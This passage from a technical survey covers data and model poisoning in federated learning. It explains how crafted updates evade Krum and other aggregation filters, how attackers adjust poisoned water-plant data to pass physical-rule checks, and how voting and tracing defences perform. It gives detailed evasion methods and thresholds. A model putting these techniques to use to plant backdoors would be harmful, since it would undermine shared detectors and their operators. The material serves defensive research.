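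The experiments didn't include an attacker who uses the backdoor selectively. The payments company could add its pattern only for applicants who fall just short of approval and whose bank data already resemble those of people who repaid. The pattern would then appear with much the same bank data as it did in training, so a check between the parties would have little to detect. The company couldn't help applicants with very poor bank records this way, but it could still get borderline applicants approved.

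## Water plants that train together without showing their records

In vertical federated learning, the label holder receives an embedding for every record, but the coordinator of a horizontal system receives only model updates, each of which combines the effects of thousands of records. In the September 2026 preprint *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues propose a way to test the records themselves while the data stays with its owners.

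The data owners are water plants that want to train an intrusion detector together. A single plant sees few attacks and runs within a narrow range of conditions, so a detector trained only on its data often works badly elsewhere. But each plant's logs of tank levels, flows and pump states are commercially sensitive. The shared detector is an autoencoder that reconstructs ten consecutive readings at a time and raises an alarm when its reconstruction error exceeds the 99.5th percentile of errors on clean data.

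A dishonest plant can add readings from an attack to its training data as if they were normal operation. The shared autoencoder then learns to reconstruct those readings well, so it may fail to raise an alarm when the same attack later happens at any of the plants.

### How a coordinator compares updates

If the current parameters are $\theta$ and plant $i$'s training changes them to $\theta_i$, the plant's update is $\Delta_i=\theta_i-\theta$. With plain averaging, every plant's update affects the shared model, so most defences look for updates that differ from the rest or limit how much any one update can change the model.

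Krum, a rule from 2017, scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours. With $n$ plants, of which the coordinator expects at most $m$ to be dishonest, the score is

$$s(\Delta_i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-m-2$ closest other updates. Krum uses the single update with the lowest score and discards the others. It is the k-nearest-neighbour idea applied to updates, with the honest majority as reference data.

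FLTrust doesn't depend on a majority. The coordinator trains on a small clean data set of its own, obtains a trusted update $\Delta_0$, and weights each plant's update by the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_0)=\frac{\Delta_i^{\top}\Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}$$

FoolsGold compares the plants' updates over many rounds and reduces the weight of plants whose updates keep pointing in the same direction as each other's. It assumes that accounts run by one attacker send more similar updates than honest plants do. Krum relies on nearly the opposite assumption, since it selects an update that lies close to others.

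Three simpler rules treat all plants alike. Norm clipping shortens any update that exceeds a set length. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging.

Some systems encrypt the updates so that the coordinator learns only their sum and can't compare individual plants. A plant can still prove in zero knowledge that the length of its hidden update is within a set limit, but the proof doesn't restrict the update's direction.

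### Small changes that pass the comparison

Honest updates differ because plants have different equipment and daily routines, and an attacker can hide within those differences. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an early attack of this kind, in which dishonest participants shift many parameters at once, each by an amount within the normal spread of honest updates.

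Krum can select such an update over an honest one because the crafted update can lie closer to the honest updates than they lie to one another. Suppose that honest updates have $d$ parameters and scatter independently around their mean with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each one. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$. A crafted update that equals the mean plus $z\sigma$ in every parameter is at a squared distance of about $d(1+z^2)\sigma^2$ from each honest one, which is smaller if $z$ is below 1.

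Collusion lets the attacker move the crafted update further from the honest mean. With ten plants and $m=3$, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its five nearest neighbours. If three dishonest plants send identical updates, each has two neighbours at distance zero and three honest ones, for a score of $3d(1+z^2)\sigma^2$. Once $z$ exceeds 1, an honest update's five nearest neighbours are all honest, and its score is $10d\sigma^2$. Krum therefore selects the crafted update as long as $z$ stays below about 1.5. The same trick defeated the nearest-neighbour filter on pooled emails.

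Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, attacked newer filters too. Their attacker sees all the honest updates before sending its own and knows the coordinator's rule exactly. Against Krum, it starts with the update that would plant the backdoor best and moves it towards the honest average:

$$\Delta'=\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{bad}}+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{honest}}$$

The attacker runs Krum on its own computer and searches for the largest $\alpha$ at which Krum still picks $\Delta'$. If a rule uses a differentiable score, the attacker adds that score to its training objective, as VTarbel does with its copied detector.

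The experiments planted backdoors in an image classifier trained by 20 participants on CIFAR-10. FLAME groups updates by angle, clips them and adds noise. Multi-Metrics combines three distance measures and keeps the 30% of updates with the lowest scores.

| Rule | Dishonest participants needed | Attack success at that number | After adding fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97% | 27% with 8 dishonest |
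| Norm clipping | 1 | 90% | 68% with 4 dishonest |
| FLAME | 2 | 56% | 14% with 8 dishonest |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 85% with 2 dishonest |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 99% | 36% with 8 dishonest |

Multi-Metrics also weights the updates it keeps by the number of records each participant claims to have, so a dishonest participant whose update is kept can increase its influence by claiming a huge number.

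The last column of the table shows the remedy Fenaux and colleagues propose. A filter forces the attacker to stay close to the honest updates, which usually makes the backdoor weak. The coordinator then fine-tunes the combined model on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data, which tends to erase weak backdoors. Fine-tuning alone fails because the attacker can send a large update that embeds the backdoor too deeply to erase.

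Fenaux and colleagues call the combinations with Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics undefeated, but they count an attack as defeated when it succeeds less than 50% of the time. A backdoor that works in 36% of attempts could still be useful to an attacker. They also argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on the filter plus fine-tuning, because both depend on how far the update deviates from the honest average. But the effects of two updates of the same length can differ in how well they survive fine-tuning, so an attacker who optimised for survival might do better.

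### Rules that connect a plant's readings

All of these methods test the update without examining the data behind it. Nijsse and colleagues add a gate that tests a plant's training records before the coordinator accepts its update. The gate checks the records against physical relations between columns, much as a lender can check a monthly payment by recalculating it from the other terms of the loan.

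The first kind of rule is conservation of mass. If a tank has a constant cross-section $A$, its level changes over an interval $\Delta t$ by

$$\Delta L=\frac{\Delta t}{A}\Big(\sum Q_{\text{in}}-\sum Q_{\text{out}}\Big)$$

where the $Q$s are the flows through the connected pipes. Suppose a tank has a cross-section of 2 square metres and takes in one litre per second more than it releases. In five seconds it gains five litres, so the level should rise by 2.5 millimetres. In one recorded attack, someone lowered a sensor's reading by a millimetre per second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. Neither reading had to be unusual in itself for the rule to fail.

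The second kind of rule links a pump or valve to a flow meter. The meter should show roughly the pump's usual flow when the pump runs and zero when it stops. The gate skips the moments when a pump is switching on or off.

A program finds the rules in a clean recording. It looks for pumps and valves whose state splits a flow into distinct levels, and it fits each tank's level changes to the metered flows by linear regression. A rule's residual $r$ is the measured value minus the predicted one, and its tolerance is 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of $|r|$ on separate clean data. A row breaks a rule if $|r|$ exceeds the tolerance, and the gate rejects a plant's data if more than 1% of the rows break at least one rule.

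The gate is therefore an outlier test that measures only the mismatch between columns, like the loan applicant's high income and low spending, and ignores how far each value lies from its column's mean. Here every column in a rule belongs to the same plant, so plants don't have to combine their data to run the check.

Tests on single columns can't replace such rules, as one of the study's fabrications, channel roll, shows. The attacker shifts the pump and valve columns by five minutes and moves the values pushed past the end back to the start. A shortened example with one pump shows the effect.

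| Step | Flow (m³/h) | Pump, honest | Pump, shifted by one step | Rule holds after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | On | Off | No |
| 2 | 2.5 | On | On | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Off | On | No |
| 4 | 0 | Off | Off | Yes |

The shifted column still contains two "on" and two "off" values, so its mean, variance, range and histogram are unchanged. But the pump values are inconsistent with the flow meter readings in half of the rows. In the study's recordings, this fabrication broke a rule in 28 to 97% of rows on average, depending on the plant and the set of rules.

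Another fabrication multiplies the flows by 1.3 and leaves the tank levels unchanged. It broke rules in 27 to 99% of rows. Nijsse and colleagues say that ordinary tests on single columns would miss it because every value stays within its normal range. That is true of a range check, but a test of column means could well detect the 30% rise in average flow.

An attacker can also cut honest recordings into pieces and rearrange them. Each piece is still physically consistent, so violations occur only where pieces join. These violations affected at most 0.36% of rows, and the altered data was not flagged.

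### Ten simulated plants, three of them dishonest

The main experiments use recordings from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for security research, with 51 sensors and actuators. The researchers used seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks, which they divided into 35 incidents.

The normal recording was split into consecutive slices. The first 30% supplied the rules, the coordinator received 20%, and ten simulated plants received 5% each, or about six and a half hours. Three dishonest plants replaced a quarter of their rows with attack data and repeated those rows in training until they made up half of each plant's training data.

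The gate rejected none of 25 honest slices: ten from SWaT, ten from WADI (a water distribution testbed) and five from BATADAL (a simulated city network). Even if the slices were independent, this result would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 11%. The slices are also easier to accept than data from separate plants would be, because each was checked against rules from its own installation. Nijsse and colleagues describe the set-up as a utility with several sites of one design. Plants with different tanks would need different rules, and someone would have to make sure that a dishonest plant didn't supply the "clean" recording for its own rules.

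The 1% limit on rows that break a rule also leaves little room for change in either direction. In the worst honest slice, 0.51% of rows broke a rule, so the gate would have rejected that slice at a limit of 0.5%. At a limit of 2% or more, the gate admitted nearly all the data that attackers had adjusted to pass.

Nijsse and colleagues measured damage by the detection rate on the attacks that the dishonest plants had chosen to hide. The four data attacks were replayed recordings of real attacks, channel roll, a reshuffling of pump states among similar operating conditions, and small shifts optimised to do harm. The next table shows how seven update rules performed without the gate.

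| Update rule | Poisoned updates admitted | Detection rate lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 6.0–8.6 |
| Median | 100% | 4.2–6.2 |
| Norm clipping | 100% | 2.7–6.5 |
| FoolsGold | 73–100% | 4.0 with channel roll, 6.0 with optimised shifts |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 1.4–5.3 |
| FLTrust | 8–11% | 1.4–2.0 |
| Krum | 0% | 9.2 |

Four of the seven rules admitted 73 to 100% of the poisoned updates. Three of these four are designed never to reject a whole update, so the losses are more informative than the admission rates. Krum kept out every poisoned update but still lost the most, 9.2 points under every attack, because it uses only one plant's update in each round and discards what the other honest plants have learned. None of the attackers in this comparison tried to get past Krum, so the result doesn't contradict the calculation above.

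FLTrust did well, but its trusted data came from the same recording as the plants' data. A real coordinator would need a representative clean recording of its own. These figures also come from only three runs per attack. In a larger experiment with 20 runs, FLTrust admitted 22% of the updates trained on replayed attacks.

In the three-run comparison, the gate rejected every dishonest plant's data. In the larger experiment, it rejected all 60 fabricated data sets but admitted 3 of the 60 data sets that contained replayed attacks.

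### Which attacks the rules can see

The gate can only reject an attack that contradicts the plant's meters. The program first found five rules for SWaT, which detected 12 of the 35 attacks but missed a ten-hour attack on the filtration stage. Nijsse and colleagues then relaxed the program's settings to accept tank equations that explain 40% of the variation in level instead of 60%. The resulting nine rules detected 20 attacks, including the ten-hour one, and the share of honest rows that broke a rule rose from 0.21% to 0.36%.

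Because the researchers introduced the larger set after seeing what the smaller one had missed, the count of 20 detections may be somewhat optimistic for a new plant. The share of attack time covered rose from 10% to 82%, but most of this gain comes from a single ten-hour incident. At one reading every five seconds, that incident accounts for 7,200 of the 10,931 rows in all 35 attacks.

WADI has fewer meters and doesn't measure the flow at every consumer outlet, so the program found seven pump and valve rules but no reliable tank equation. These rules detected 3 of 14 attacks. The gate admitted 3% of the data sets with channel roll and 23.5% of those with rescaled flows. The WADI results can't show whether the gate reduces harm either, because even without a defence, the poisoning never lowered the detection rate by as much as one point.

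On HAI, a testbed with a boiler and steam turbine, the program found only three weak equations and the gate admitted everything.

### An attacker who adjusts the data to fit

Starting from poisoned data $\tilde X$, an informed attacker looks for the closest data $X$ that pass:

$$\min_X\|X-\tilde X\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad |r_j(x_t)|\le 0.95\,\varepsilon_j$$

for every row $x_t$ and every rule $j$ that applies to it, where $\varepsilon_j$ is the tolerance. The attacker changes the flows and levels, leaves the on/off states alone, and stops when fewer than 0.5% of rows break a rule or after 30 attempts.

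With nine rules, 38 of 60 adjusted data sets passed the gate, so the gate excluded an average of 1.1 of the three dishonest plants. With five rules, 51 of 60 passed.

The adjustment also weakens the poison. Nijsse and colleagues measure the share of the damage removed as

$$1-\frac{R_{\text{honest}}-R_{\text{gate}}}{R_{\text{honest}}-R_{\text{attack}}}$$

where each $R$ is the detection rate on the targeted attacks: with only the honest plants, with the gate in place, and with the unadjusted attack and no gate. For replayed attacks and nine rules, the result is 78% across five update rules, with a 95% interval from 57 to 97%. Of these 78 points, 55 come from the attacker's own adjustments and 23 from rejecting the data sets that it couldn't repair. With five rules, rejection added no significant benefit.

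The 78% reflects small absolute differences. With plain averaging, the detector caught 19.8% of the targeted attack time with honest plants only, 13.3% under the replay attack and 18.6% with the gate, so even an unpoisoned detector missed about four fifths of it. The 78% also leaves out runs in which the attack did less than one point of damage, including 9 of the 20 runs with plain averaging. The detector's overall F1 stayed at 0.77 throughout, so an operator watching only F1 would not have noticed the attack.

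The experiment may underestimate the gate's effectiveness. In one adjusted data set, a flow meter read −62 cubic metres per hour, which a simple range check would reject. An attacker could add the range to its constraints, but this would probably weaken the attack somewhat further.

In other respects, the experiment favours the gate. The attacker searches for the nearest data that pass rather than the most harmful. Nijsse and colleagues also chose the target attacks at random, whereas an attacker who knew the rules could pick one of the 15 that the rules don't detect and replay it unchanged. They acknowledge that an attacker who optimises against both the rules and the update filter would be a stronger threat than the one they tested.

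The gate does not protect against a plant that trains on honest data and then alters the update. When dishonest plants reversed the direction of their updates or enlarged them, the gate admitted every one, and plain averaging lost 7.1 points to reversal and 8.8 to enlargement. FLTrust kept the loss to 1.5 points or less for all four such attacks in the study. The coordinator therefore needs to test updates as well as use the gate.

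### Proving that hidden records obey the rules

Nijsse and colleagues let each plant prove in zero knowledge that its records obey the rules, so the coordinator never has to see the records. Each rule compares a weighted sum with a limit, so proving compliance takes little computation.

The plant first sends the coordinator a hash, a short fingerprint that fixes the contents of 1,024 rows. After receiving the hash, the coordinator announces a random number that selects 32 of those rows. The plant returns a proof that the selected rows belong to the fingerprinted data and that at most one of them breaks a rule. The proof is 806 bytes long, and it takes 12 seconds to produce on an ordinary workstation and 0.29 seconds to check.

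Checking 32 rows is enough to catch crude fabrications. When about 21% of rows broke a rule, as in one data set with channel roll, the data failed the check 99.8% of the time. Honest data passed 98.5% of the time. If each of the 25 training rounds used a new random draw, an honest plant would have about a 31% chance of failing at least once, though it would miss only the rounds it failed.

The sample is much less strict than the full 1% limit. If 2% of rows break a rule, the chance of finding at most one among 32 is

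$$0.98^{32}+32\times0.02\times0.98^{31}\approx0.87$$

About half of all data sets with 5% of rows in violation would still pass. The damage figures come from a gate that checked every row, and its benefit shrank when the limit rose to 2%. The sampled proof would therefore probably prevent less of the damage from an attacker who adjusts its data.

The larger weakness is that nothing connects the proof to the update, so a plant can fingerprint honest records, pass the check and then train on poisoned ones. Nijsse and colleagues say that the gate doesn't stop such a plant. Their guarantee assumes that each plant trains only on the data it committed to. The protected-hardware audit described earlier for vertical systems has the reverse limitation, because it can check a computation but not whether the original records were true.

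A proof that covered the training itself would close the gap, but it still takes too much computation for neural networks. The coordinator could also have the plant reveal its data for randomly chosen rounds so that someone can repeat the training, but the data from those rounds would no longer be private.

The proofs also have two smaller drawbacks. The rules are public, so anyone can learn something from them about how a plant is built. And when a proof fails, the coordinator doesn't learn which rule was broken, so it can't tell an honest plant with a faulty sensor from an attacker.

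### Separate models that vote

When the owners secret-share their records, a dishonest owner has no separate update to tamper with, but the servers can't inspect the records for poison. SafeNet, a system by Chaudhari and colleagues, does not have to recognise the poison. Each owner trains its own model and secret-shares the finished model instead of the training records, and the models then vote on each prediction.

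The filter that drops inaccurate models uses validation records from every owner, which made up 10% of each owner's data in the experiments. A backdoored model usually passes because it behaves normally until the trigger appears, so protection against backdoors comes from the vote.

It's easy to calculate how much protection a particular vote gives. If the winning answer has $c_1$ votes and the runner-up has $c_2$, each dishonest owner can move one vote and so reduce the lead by two. The result is safe against

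$$t=\Big\lceil\frac{c_1-c_2}{2}\Big\rceil-1$$

dishonest owners. A vote of 15 to 5 withstands any four of them, whatever they did to their data or their models.

In a task with handwritten ones and sevens, SafeNet reduced the backdoor's success from 100% to 0%, even when up to 9 of 20 owners were poisoned. It was less effective when the attacker targeted images that honest models found difficult. In a test with ten owners and a data set of clothing images, one dishonest owner changed the answer for 32% of such images, because the honest models' votes were already divided.

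Voting also lowers accuracy when each owner has little data. On CIFAR-10, single owners' models were right 54% of the time, the vote 63%, and a model trained on all the data 65%. The vote was both correct and provably safe on 52% of images against one dishonest owner and 40% against two. SafeNet made secret-shared training up to 39 times faster on one neural network, because the owners did most of the work on their own computers, but each prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5.

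Voting would work less well for the water plants than for these images. It is less accurate when the owners' data differ, and a detector trained at one plant often works badly at another. In a federation of ten plants, nine of the votes on each plant's data would come from other plants. Nobody has tested SafeNet on such data, so the loss of accuracy is unknown. With only two owners, such as the bank and the payments company, voting cannot rely on an honest majority.

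### Tracing a mistake back to an owner

UTrace, the system of Rose and colleagues, ranks the owners by how strongly their records pushed the model towards a suspicious prediction. To measure this, it compares the gradient of each training record $z$ with the gradient of the suspicious case $\hat z$ at several saved points $t$ during training, with learning rate $\eta_t$:

$$I(z,\hat z)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(\theta_t;z),\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t;\hat z)\big)$$

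An owner's score is the average of its $k$ highest values. Averaging over all of an owner's records would hide a small amount of poison. Suppose five of an owner's 5,000 records are poisoned and have values of 0.9, while the rest have values near zero. The overall average is 0.0009, but the average of the top 32 is 0.14. Rose and colleagues found that $k = 32$ worked well for several attacks on CIFAR-10.

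The older method, Camel, removes one owner's influence from the model and checks whether the mistake disappears. If two owners hold the same poisoned record, removing either one's influence may leave the mistake in place. For given model parameters, the gradient comparison gives a poisoned record the same score no matter how many copies exist.

The next table shows the percentage of dishonest owners that UTrace identified among ten owners on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The first two attacks use wrong labels, while the last two alter images slightly and keep the correct labels.

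| Attack | One dishonest owner | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible trigger) | 99.8 | 99.4 | 95.5 |
| Subpopulation (mislabels one group of records) | 72.2 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| Witches' Brew (targets a single image) | 50.0 | 18.8 | 0.0 |
| Sleeper Agent (hidden trigger) | 35.3 | 26.1 | 0.2 |

Attackers who spread subtle poison over several owners can therefore stay below the threshold for an accusation. UTrace's ranking of owners was more reliable than its accusations. For Witches' Brew, a dishonest owner always had the highest score, even when UTrace accused nobody. An investigator could use the ranking to decide whom to examine first, although it also puts an owner first when the cause is an innocent mistake. Camel was better at detecting Sleeper Agent (79% with one dishonest owner), but much worse when the attacker designed the poison to defeat Camel.

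Before any investigation, UTrace's servers must calculate and store compressed gradients for every record without seeing the records. On CIFAR-10 this took 374 hours on a fast local network, or 1,372 hours with protection against servers that break the protocol. Each later investigation took about 45 seconds, or a little over three minutes with that protection.

Someone also has to notice the mistake and report it. People may eventually notice a misclassified image or a wrongly approved loan. In the water plants, the poisoning makes the detector miss attacks, so the operators would first have to discover an attack without its help. Rose and colleagues tested only classifiers, and an autoencoder would need a different definition of the suspicious case.
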